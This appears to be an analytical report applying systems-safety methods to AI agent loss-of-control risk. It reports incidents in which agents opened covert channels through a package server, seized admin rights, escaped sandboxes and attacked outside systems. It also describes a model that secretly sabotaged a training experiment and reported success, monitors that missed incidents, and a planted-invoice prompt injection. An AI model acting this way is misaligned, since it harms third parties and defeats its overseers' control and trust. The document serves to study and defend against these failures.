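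Barrett and colleagues' list of causes covers only the simplest case. It leaves out systems with several interacting agents, AI that modifies its own training, and AI that acts as the controller, which is half of an agent's double role. They also say that their framework does not address alignment, although the list includes misaligned goals and deception. This is consistent if the list is meant to show where a misaligned system would break the control loop, not how to build an aligned one. Mylius had earlier applied STPA to an AI coding agent, and Barrett and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

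### Commands without an owner

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an agent at work more fully. It considers a company that develops advanced AI and lets its engineers use an AI agent to write code. The agent may be able to change the software that the company uses to train and test its models. The paper defines loss of control as the situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

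Carlucci and colleagues built the imaginary company from public documents and assumed that it already had reasonable safeguards, including human code review, automated monitoring, restricted permissions and an incident response team. They then analyzed it with three methods, including STPA.

They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to examine how the company was supposed to be governed. STECA starts from a description of how a system is meant to operate, usually before anyone has designed it in detail. For each command, analysts record who gives it, what it controls and what feedback returns, and they count any blank entry as a finding.

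AI companies do not publish a single description of this kind. Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and current law. It contained 21 control relationships, and they found about 50 points where it was incomplete or inconsistent. Four commands had no named owner:

- Maintain the policy on which sensitive internal resources the model may use.
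- Assess the risk of a catastrophe from the company's internal use of its models, and summarize it every quarter.
- Pause or restrict a model, or hand its work to a weaker but more trusted one.
- Report safety incidents to the regulator.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Outsiders should therefore be able to find out who is responsible for the assessments and the reports. Companies may well have people doing all four jobs without naming them in public, so the finding shows only that outsiders can't check whether the jobs are being done. That is a smaller problem than the jobs not being done at all.

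The public documents did describe access controls, a list of commands the agent may run without approval, automated tests of security-related code, and restricted environments for running the agent. But they did not identify who wrote and updated the rules for any of these four safeguards. Code reviewers examine one change at a time, so they may approve a long series of reasonable exceptions without anyone considering what those exceptions together allow the agent to do.

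Carlucci and colleagues also report an imbalance of authority. A senior safety executive can expand deployment by allowing temporary internal use of a model before its full audit is complete, but they found no named person with matching authority to reduce it. The imbalance is less clear in their own table of control relationships, which gives the same executive power over "scaling decisions", including restrictions on where a model is deployed. The clearer gap is that the documents mention an ability to pull back a model already in use without specifying who can order it, so employees could lose time finding out in an emergency.

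### Interventions that come too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a control structure with a safety and security team at the top, then a software engineer, then the AI agent, and the company's code at the bottom. The engineer and the agent are each both a controller and a controlled process. The safety team can shut the agent down or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The engineer can shut it down too, and can give it instructions and change its permissions. The agent's own commands are to write code and run other programs.

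In one unsafe control action, the safety team orders a shutdown after the agent has produced something harmful. The order is correct and the agent may obey it at once, but it comes too late to prevent the harm. The team might be late because the company's procedure for approving a shutdown is slow, or because the warning was waiting in a queue.

The public documents suggest that such delays are realistic. Where they give a figure, a person reviews a flagged interaction after about 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 more actions in that time. Whether this matters depends on what the agent can do. A person can easily undo a change to a draft, but other software may already be using a change to a live system.

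Carlucci and colleagues derive a constraint from this hazard: the company must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. If it cannot, it must slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up. The company would lose some of the speed it wanted from the agent, but no one would have to predict what the agent will do wrong.

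### Drift without a failure

A company could lose control gradually even if every command had an owner and its reviewers were fast enough. Carlucci and colleagues looked for this kind of gradual loss using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts using FRAM divide the work into activities and record each one's inputs and outputs, what must be true before it starts, what it uses up, what regulates it and how much time it has. They then trace how ordinary variation in one activity affects the others, because several variations that are each acceptable alone can together cause an accident.

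The model had six activities, including writing code with the agent, reviewing the code, monitoring the agent and setting policy. The most important finding came from the way policy affects all the main activities at once. Over several months, managers grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions, analysts delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision is sensible, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster, and they all weaken control. As a result, safeguards that should catch one another's misses could all start missing the same problems.

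Three other patterns could also weaken control:

- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring is still set for the old one.
- The agent's code gradually fills the codebase, including the tests. Any consistent mistake it makes becomes part of the standard for judging its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code, and then check whether the code fits the explanation when they should be judging it independently.

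FRAM fit less naturally than the other two methods. Its users normally assume that technology behaves consistently and that people supply most of the variation, whereas an AI agent's output varies about as much as a person's. They also assume that nobody is working against the controls. And FRAM is meant for studying how people really do their jobs, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how those jobs were supposed to be done. The four patterns are therefore plausible predictions, which a company could test by tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the time between an alert and a response. It could give the full details only to an auditor.

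### Long lists and no ranking

Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their findings, because they had no incident histories or other operating data from which to estimate likelihood. Ranking the hazards by severity would not help much, because seven of the eight can lead to the same serious loss, in which people lose control of the company's code or infrastructure. A company would need its own records to decide what to fix first.

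They say that all three methods produced findings that tests of the model alone would have missed. That is true, but it is a weak comparison, since testing a model cannot reveal who in the company is allowed to switch it off. They did not try a management audit, and a competent one might also have found the missing owners. They also acknowledge that other analysts could have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

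Some of the list came from a language model, which proposed about 250 loss scenarios that a separate instance then grouped into 35 broader types. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used GPT-4o to analyze a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The model produced 1,159 hazards for less than two dollars and helped merge them into 50. One useful result was that the chatbot might recommend trails in dangerous conditions. Another was that the system had no central dashboard for monitoring its performance, but that is not a hazard under the *STPA Handbook*'s rules because it describes a missing remedy.

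Hazard-analysis tools can have control problems of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of one that uses a language model. The hazards included a request to the model that the tool never logged, and a report emailed before anyone had resolved its validation errors. An engineer who relies on such a tool should include it in the control structure.

### Does changing the structure change behavior?

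In one loss scenario from the coding-agent analysis, each controller assumes another is dealing with a problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied the same failure in teams of AI agents and tested which changes to a team would prevent it. Their experiment tests the assumption behind STPA that the division of responsibilities affects safety even when the components stay the same. It does not test STPA itself, because they did not derive the changes from it.

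In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

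A single agent usually gave more weight to catching sepsis than a team did. The ordinary team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and each programmer wrote one part. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the popular articles were often misinformation. The table shows each arrangement's average improvement over the ordinary team across five Claude models. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second.

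| Arrangement | Sepsis task (percentage points) | News task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers. The manager made that agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change anyone's code. The manager wrote the safety document, a statement of the safety requirements, before dividing up the work.

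On the sepsis task, naming a lead made the team about as safe as a single agent. The team remained less safe than a single agent when every programmer was told that they were personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem they saw, and when the programmers reviewed one another's work. This supports the concern about commands without an owner, at least for teams of AI agents. A group chat helped some models a lot but did not help others.

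The transcripts suggest why the lead helped. In ordinary teams, often nobody ran the finished program on real data, and agents who noticed missed sepsis cases were less likely to try to fix them. Differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix accounted for 76% of the improvement from naming a lead. This does not prove that those behaviors caused the improvement, because Srinivasan and colleagues randomized the team structures but only observed what the agents did within them.

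The lead mainly changed which goal the team favored, so a higher safety score does not mean the team wrote a better program. A program that treated every patient would catch every case, but at four times the target cost. A hospital might reasonably want a different balance between safety and cost.

The safety lead made almost no difference on the news task. Ordinary teams discovered the harm in only about 7% of runs there, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, and the three behaviors explained much less of the gap. Adding the safety document produced a clear improvement, but a smaller one than using a single agent. A company that only names a safety lead might therefore see little improvement.

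A company also could not predict a team's behavior from tests of one agent. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap between single agent and team on the sepsis task, at about 59 percentage points, and the smallest on the news task, at about 3. Developers who plan to deploy a team need to test that team on the kind of work it will do.

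## Can an analysis that sets intent aside cope with adaptive attackers and goal-directed agents?

Analysts can leave intent out while they list losses, hazards and unsafe commands. They need to consider it when they look for causes and choose defenses, because an attacker who adapts, or an AI agent pursuing a goal, can get around measures that would stop an accident. This position is narrower than Leveson's claim that intent is irrelevant when the consequences are the same, but it keeps most of what Young and Leveson wanted, which was to start from the system rather than from its attackers.

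### A constraint that holds for everyone

The argument for setting intent aside rests on the definition of a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. An attacker can't make conditions worse than that, so a constraint that keeps the system out of the hazardous state prevents the loss no matter who tries to cause it.

The same unsafe command can also have different causes. An agent may pay a thief because it misread an account number, because text hidden in an invoice deceived it, or because it was pursuing a goal of its own. If the bank refuses every payment to a new account until someone has confirmed the account with the supplier, it blocks the payment in all three cases.

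STPA analysts are also used to controllers with their own aims. Barrett and colleagues point out that control structures have always included people, who can deceive and act with malice too. They accept that an AI system may differ from a person in speed and the scale on which it can deceive.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that a constraint can hold against a determined attacker. The researchers built a program that attacked AI models and revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds based on their responses. They ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations of defenses. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was ordinary application code that checked each response before it reached the user. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, and it worked without any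 information about who was asking or why.

A secret is easy to guard this way because a simple program can recognize it, but recognizing every harmful action an agent might take is much harder.

The argument also has a gap, because the "worst case" in STPA's definition applies to the environment and not to the safeguards inside the system. An engineer can assume the worst about the weather and still assume that the device enforcing a constraint works as designed, even though attackers and agents can target that device.

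### Agents that open new channels

Analysts examine the commands and feedback in their diagram, so they can miss a channel that nobody has opened yet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that opened several. The company was training and testing models in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and in many of them the agents had no internet access and no permitted way to communicate with one another. They could install software from an internal package server, and they discovered that they could also leave each other messages there and make the server send requests to the internet for them.

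A control structure drawn beforehand would probably have shown the package server as a source of software, with no arrow from one agent to another. The agents used the server to send each other messages and to reach the internet. They also obtained administrator rights to it, which gave them control of part of the barrier meant to contain them. In July 2026, some of them used their internet access to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of solutions to a hacking test.

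Analysts can answer this objection by writing scenarios in which the agent acts deliberately. In step four, they can ask how an agent might use each component for something other than its purpose. This requires a diagram of everything the agent can reach, including things no one expects it to command. Such a diagram would have included the package server. Analysts can also state the hazard without knowing the channel. "An agent under test can act on outside systems" covers the message board, the server and any other route the agents might have found.

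This answer is limited because the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the server, which no diagram shows. A constraint on such an agent therefore needs more than one control to enforce it. OpenAI has since added network controls intended to prevent an agent from reaching the internet just by breaking into a single service.

### Feedback that fails when it matters

A worn sensor gives false readings whether or not anyone is relying on them. An attacker can choose to falsify just the readings that would reveal the attack, as Stuxnet's creators did when they replayed normal data to the centrifuges' operators. An agent could similarly behave well whenever it suspects a test.

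In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside computers installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet it was using as a simulation.

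Anthropic then checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One kind reads a model's reasoning afterwards and looks for sabotage or serious recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, so the model did not falsify feedback as Stuxnet did. But its answers about its own behavior depended on the expected reader. When asked partway through whether it might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question came with a promise that the answer was private.

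An agent's explanation is therefore weak feedback, even if the agent is not lying. The insulin pump had a similar weakness, since its controller had data on how much insulin it had ordered but not on how much had left the syringe. Developers can instead measure what the agent did from network and file records it cannot change. If the agent can take over the machine that keeps the records, as the agents at OpenAI took over the package server, the records are no more reliable than its explanation.

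### Defenses that invite a changed attack

A defense that does well against known attacks can fail against attacks that adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defenses against prompt injection that rearrange or mark the text a model reads so that it keeps to the user's request. The success rate was as low as 1% for a fixed set of attacks, but above 95% against both defenses when the attacks adapted to them. Human attackers succeeded 265 times against one defense and 178 times against the other.

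In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique for producing "universal" jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) applies the rule that a defense should be tested against an attacker who knows it and adapts to it. Tramèr and colleagues had established this rule earlier for a different kind of attack on AI models.

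These results are worst for defenses that depend on the model's judgment. The check in application code held, so they don't show that every constraint will fail. But agents can also adapt to measures outside the model. At OpenAI, the security team closed a known route to administrator rights on July 5 and later rebuilt the package server, which wiped the message board. By July 8 the agents had built a new message board.

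So a company needs to go through the four steps more than once. Carlucci and colleagues derive a constraint that a company can use to decide when to repeat them. Safeguards must match what the deployed model can do, and if the model becomes too capable for them, the company must notice and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Fixing a flaw is another good reason to repeat the analysis, since whoever was exploiting it will probably look for another.

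Red teams can supply scenarios that analysts would not think of. Wargames, in which one group plays the attacker or the agent and another plays the defenders, can test the people as well as the software. In OpenAI's incident, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the board was. Rehearsing such an incident might have exposed that gap in reporting earlier.

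Neither repeated analysis nor red teaming can keep up with an automated attacker. In the tests of prompt injection defenses, two of three well-known models with default safety settings leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, while an STPA takes days or months. Between analyses, a company has to be able to detect an attack it didn't foresee and stop the system.

### When better information does not help

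If a controller gives an unsafe command because its process model is wrong, the natural remedy is better information. The pilots in the flight simulator stopped braking too hard once they could feel the aircraft's nose dip. A controller with a different goal may not respond this way. Barrett and colleagues include a loss scenario in which an AI has goals other than those its controller assumes, and obeys commands only when they help with those goals or don't interfere with them. More information would not make such a system obey, and might only help it choose when to disobey.

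Anthropic's researchers tested something close to this. They restarted the models partway through the recorded incidents, changed what the models had seen, and counted how often the models still acted against systems outside the exercise. The reruns involved no real systems.

| Model | What the researchers added | Acted without it | Acted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
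| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that it was on the real internet | About 45% | About 45% |

Opus 4.7 behaved much like a mistaken controller. It had already recognized that the company was real, but it assumed that the exercise covered the company's system. Its behavior therefore changed in response to information about permission, but not information about the business.

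With the added signs, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions did not change. It stopped trying to upload the package by the original route only when it was told unmistakably that it had reached a live computer on the public internet.

A second incident involving Mythos 5 occurred in July 2026, when AISI was testing the model's hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on. The model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no harm resulted.

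Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed that run in simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model reads when it resumes a long task, adding up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of these edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

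Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way let it finish its task. Neither a simple mistake nor a fixed hostile goal explains this well. Thomas's version of step four distinguishes a controller with wrong information from one that has the right information and gives an unsafe command anyway. Mythos 5 looked like one or the other depending on whether someone was questioning it or letting it work. Analysts should write both scenarios for an agent and not assume that a remedy for one will work for the other.

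The placement of information may matter as much as its content. Anthropic found that a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came right before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Placement could explain why a single line worked in Anthropic's test while 16 edits to a summary failed in AISI's, although the two tests differed in other ways.

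The objection that remedies depend on causes is correct. The best reply is to choose, where possible, a remedy that works without the agent's cooperation. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as planned. AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, likewise writes that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

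Isolation works for a test but not for an agent whose job is to send email or change live software, so for such an agent the cause of its misbehavior matters again. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model began looking for other targets after its assigned machine shut down. In reruns where the instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing the machine. Permission to give up is a simple and apparently effective remedy for an agent that is trying too hard to finish, but it would not stop one that is following a thief's hidden instructions.

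### The agent as an insider

Shah and colleagues propose treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, which makes it possible to plan without settling what the agent wants. Companies limit what any one employee can do alone without waiting for proof of dishonesty. They can likewise give an agent only the access its task requires, keep records that it cannot alter, and require someone else's approval for actions that are hard to undo. These limits are useful whether an outsider has planted instructions, training has left the agent with a bad tendency, or the agent is merely wrong.

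Precautions against human insiders need some changes for AI models, because they are often designed to catch a person with a grievance or a bribe. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models kept to their assigned exercises, although one repeatedly tried to give up, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task. A search for disloyalty would have found nothing, because the models were recklessly doing what they had been asked to do.

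Requiring a second approval also assumes the second party judges independently. At OpenAI, one agent paused because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and continued. A second agent is a poor approver if the first can talk to it, particularly if both run on the same model.

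All this takes time and money, and some of it may guard against behavior that seldom occurs. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage. That is reassuring about agents that work against their employer, but it provides little evidence about recklessness, which caused the damage in the incidents. A company can set the limits according to what an agent could damage, without estimating the agent's loyalty. An agent that can change live systems would get strict limits, and one that drafts text would get light ones.

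### Methods that assume good faith

Some methods would need more than an extra scenario to deal with a strategic opponent. One is FRAM, which Carlucci and colleagues used to trace how a company's safeguards could weaken over months. They acknowledge that an agent adapting its behavior to evade monitoring would violate FRAM's assumption that people and systems are doing their best. The four patterns they found can all occur without such an agent.

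FRAM can still help to find openings for an adaptive attacker or goal-directed agent. In one of the patterns, analysts delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. An agent trying to evade those rules would only have to avoid triggering them until the analysts deleted them. A company could use FRAM to find where its safeguards are likely to weaken, and then have a red team look for ways to exploit those weaknesses.

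STPA does not assume that people or AI agents act in good faith, but analysts can still exclude those that don't. Barrett and colleagues left out of their study people who subvert controls and AI agents that do so from outside the system, so their list of causes is not much help with an outsider who steers an agent. They also leave open whether STPA could be applied to AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no control structure could contain such a system, trying to draw one might at least show its designers that they should not build it.

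### Whose intent?

People use "intent" for a human's purpose, for a goal an agent learned in training, and for an observer's judgment about either. Separating these meanings makes much of the argument over setting intent aside less difficult.

A human attacker's purpose matters in step four, when analysts ask who might want to cause each hazard and how hard that person would try. It also helps them check step one, because a thief may want something the company forgot to list as a loss, such as its customers' messages. Analysts are unlikely to identify that theft in a later step. They can ignore purpose in steps two and three, where a payment to the wrong account, for example, is an unsafe control action whatever the recipient had planned.

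An agent's learned goal also belongs in step four, mainly because it affects which remedies will work. Analysts can draw the control structure without knowing the goal, as long as they assume the agent will pursue something and therefore include everything it could use.

An agent's good behavior in a test is not enough to identify its goal. In simulated hacking exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly described such an attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. This suggests that GPT-5.5 might attack if doing so were easier. The comparison is confounded, because the newer Claude models suspected more often that they were being tested. Copies of the same model can also differ. Some of OpenAI's agents called the intrusion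 into Hugging Face unethical and left the message board, while others carried on.

No step of the analysis requires judging intent. Companies need to judge it after an incident, when they decide what to report and how to retrain a model, but this takes time and the judgment can be wrong. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test. In July, Anthropic reported that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

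The team at the Saudi petrochemical plant also misjudged intent when it mistook an attack for faulty equipment. An emergency procedure that waits for a judgment about intent will often be too slow. Under OpenAI's new rules for the most severe alerts about its models, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

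## How would one analysis handle harm caused by a user, an outsider and an agent together?

One analysis can cover all three by starting from a harmful command and treating the user, the outsider and the agent as possible causes of it. Choosing safeguards is harder, because a safeguard may depend on a person or program that is helping to cause the harm. In the following example, invented for this report, a hotel company's accounts office uses an AI agent to read email, edit supplier records and pay invoices.

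### Losses, hazards and controllers

The company wants to prevent three losses: paying money it does not owe, having a supplier stop deliveries over an unpaid bill, and leaking suppliers' confidential details. Each loss has a hazard:

- H-1: A payment that the company does not owe is on its way to the recipient.
- H-2: An invoice that the company owes is overdue.
- H-3: People with no right to suppliers' details can read them.

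A payment is "not owed" if the company does not owe that amount to the owner of the receiving account. A payment of the right amount to a thief's account is therefore "not owed", even if the invoice is genuine.

The control structure has five controllers.

| Controller | Commands | Information it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Sets what the agent may read, change and pay | Requests from the accounts office |
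| Accounts employee | Tells the agent which invoices to pay | Email and the agent's summaries |
| Agent | Edits records and orders payments | Email, records and the payment program's replies |
| Payment program | Sends money through the bank | Supplier and delivery records |
| Purchasing officer | Orders goods and services | Deliveries and contact with suppliers |

Suppliers are not in the table because they have no authority over the agent, and their email is only supposed to give it information. But a planted instruction makes the email work as a command, so the analysts should draw the route from outside senders to the agent even though nobody is allowed to give it orders that way.

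### When "pay invoice" is unsafe

The analysts next ask when the agent's command to pay an invoice would lead to a hazard.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The agent does not pay an invoice that is owed and due. | H-2 |
| Given wrongly | The agent pays an invoice that is not owed. | H-1 |
| Mistimed | The agent pays a deposit before the company has signed the contract. | H-1 |
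| Wrong duration | The agent keeps a monthly payment running after the contract has ended. | H-1 |

A full analysis would explain all four and examine the agent's other commands in the same way. The second row is enough to show how different causes combine.

### Six ways to pay an invoice that is not owed

1. Tool error: The agent orders a payment of $8,000 for chairs. The payment program sends the money, but its reply never arrives. The agent's process model still shows the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again.
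2. Careless employee: An employee cancels an order for lamps, forgets about it, and tells the agent to pay the invoice when it arrives a week later.
3. Fraudulent employee: An employee adds a friend's company to the supplier list and tells the agent to pay it for cleaning work that nobody did.
4. Planted instruction: A thief breaks into a supplier's email account and sends an invoice with hidden text, which tells any AI agent to replace the supplier's bank details. The agent replaces them and pays the thief.
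5. Altered record: The payment program refuses an invoice for 50 mattresses because the delivery record shows 40. The employee has told the agent to clear every invoice by Friday, so the agent changes the record to 50 and pays.
6. Mixture: The thief sends an invoice for 50 mattresses with the same hidden text, and the agent replaces the bank details. The payment program refuses the invoice because only 40 mattresses have arrived. The agent changes the delivery record to finish the job, and the employee approves the payment in a batch of 60 without reading it.

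*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, separately labels where a risk comes from, how it affects the agent's behavior, and what harm follows. It criticizes lists that place prompt injection beside unauthorized access, since injection is a source of risk and unauthorized access can result from it. Its four groups of sources are the user, material the agent observes, outside tools, and the agent's own reasoning. The first five scenarios would each fit one group, but the mixed scenario involves three.

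Researchers have described or simulated something close to most of these causes. In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) consider a customer support assistant that reads email, looks up records and updates tickets. They expect it to face planted instructions and services that return outdated data, reply only in part or time out, and a missing reply is enough to cause the double payment.

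*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation similar to the fraud scenario. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing a startup and had transferred $35,000 of its money to himself. The model sent 11 investors a notice based on the founder's figure of $180,000. When one investor questioned it, the model drafted a reply that left out the transfer. After the founder called the transfer's entry in the company's list of assets outdated, the model removed it. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment. In a similar run, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice at all, so a company could not assume that the model would either help or resist a dishonest employee.

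In another of their simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training experiment it was supposed to run, secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would have no effect, and then reported success. Gemini acted covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Only one of the 11 other models did so, in a single run. Gemini altered the file to defeat its task, whereas the hotel's agent alters a record to complete one, but both leave people relying on something false. Lynch and colleagues were looking for striking failures, so their results show that agents can do such things but provide little evidence of how often they would at a real company.

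### Which constraints stop which scenarios

Suppose the company considers four constraints:

- Duplicate check: The payment program must not pay the same invoice number twice.
- Employee approval: The agent must not pay an invoice until the accounts employee has approved it.
- Locked records: The agent must not change bank details or delivery records. The payment program takes both from the database, where the administrator has blocked the agent from editing them.
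- Independent confirmation: The payment program must not send money until the purchasing officer has confirmed the invoice. The officer cannot request payments. For each invoice, the officer checks that the goods or services arrived and calls the supplier, on the number in the signed contract, to check the bank details.

| Scenario | Duplicate check | Employee approval | Locked records | Independent confirmation |
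|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool error | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2. Careless employee | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Fraudulent employee | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4. Planted instruction | No | Only if the employee notices the new account | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Altered record | No | Only if the employee knows how many mattresses came | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Mixture | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The duplicate check and independent confirmation together stop all six, and both are needed. Independent confirmation does not stop the double payment because the chairs arrived, the account is correct, and the officer's one confirmation covers the invoice both times the agent pays it. The employee's approval also covers the invoice both times.

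Locking the records adds a second barrier to the three scenarios in which the agent changes them. This helps if the purchasing officer is ill or working with the thief. It doesn't stop a fraudulent employee from adding the friend's company personally, which leaves that scenario with only one barrier. The company might add another, such as requiring a second signature for every new supplier.

Employee approval is the weakest of the four safeguards here, though it is an obvious one for an agent that spends money. It might stop two scenarios, but only if the employee knows something that the agent's summary leaves out.

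### A safeguard and its controller

Employee approval fails against both the careless employee and the fraudulent one because the person who requested the payment also approves it. A careless employee who has forgotten canceling the lamps will still believe the invoice is valid and approve it, while a fraudulent employee will approve it knowingly. The purchasing officer's check works in both cases because the officer did not request the payment and can see that no lamps arrived and nobody cleaned.

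As a general rule, a safeguard counts only if its controller, the person or program that decides whether the action goes ahead, does not contribute to the harm. To apply the rule, analysts list everyone and everything that contributes to a scenario, cross out each safeguard that a contributor controls, and see which safeguards remain.

In the combined scenario, the thief, the agent and the employee all contribute to the harm. The analysts therefore cross out the employee's approval and any instruction telling the agent to check invoices carefully. The locked records and the independent confirmation remain because the administrator and the purchasing officer had no part in the scenario. If the administrator had unlocked the records for a test and forgotten to lock them again, only the confirmation would remain.

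Being part of the cause does not mean being at fault, so analysts can apply the rule without deciding what anyone intended. The records would be the same whether the employee approved the batch of 60 out of fatigue or because the thief had promised a share of the money, so the rule would exclude the approval from the cause in both cases.

A controller also needs information that the source of the harm cannot change. If the purchasing officer read the delivery record instead of counting the mattresses, the agent's false entry would deceive the officer too. If the officer called the number printed on the invoice, the thief might answer. In either case, the officer's approval would not be an independent check on the payment.

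An independent person also has to be able to stop the action. In Lynch and colleagues' simulation of the dishonest founder, a lawyer was supposed to approve the figure before investors heard it. The lawyer had no part in the fraud and rightly planned to calculate the figure from bank statements. But the requirement existed only as a written note, and the agent could send the notices without that approval. At the hotel company, the payment program enforces the purchasing officer's confirmation, so neither the employee nor the agent can skip it.

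Analysts can use the rule to decide which safeguards to exclude, but it does not establish that the remaining ones work. The duplicate check is independent of the fraudulent employee, yet it does not stop the fraud. A company also should not abolish every safeguard that the rule excludes. The employee's approval takes little effort, and an attentive employee may still notice a strange account number on an ordinary day. But the company cannot rely on that approval in scenarios where the employee contributes to the harm.

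Accountants have long applied the same idea to people by having one employee request a payment and another release it. An agent can undo that separation if both employees use it to read invoices, because one instruction planted in an invoice can mislead them both.

### Gaps in the table

The table shows one mixture, but five separate causes can combine in 26 ways, even ignoring their order. Analysts cannot work out every combination by reading across the rows. For example, the payment program compares invoices with deliveries, which would stop a thief who bills for too many mattresses unless the agent alters the delivery record. Analysts could use the rule to search for the worst combinations, by asking which contributors together would cross out every safeguard that works. For the fraudulent employee, those contributors are the employee and the purchasing officer.

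A "yes" also doesn't mean that a safeguard has no drawbacks. If the officer has to call the supplier about every invoice, some invoices that the company owes will become overdue, which is hazard H-2. The company could require confirmation only for new accounts and large sums, but a fraudulent employee could then submit several small invoices. The table doesn't show how often each cause occurs, which a company would want to know if it can't afford every safeguard.

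Some harm doesn't involve the "pay invoice" command. A planted instruction could tell the agent to email suppliers' bank details to an outsider, and none of the four constraints would prevent it. The analysts would find this harm only by examining the command to send email.

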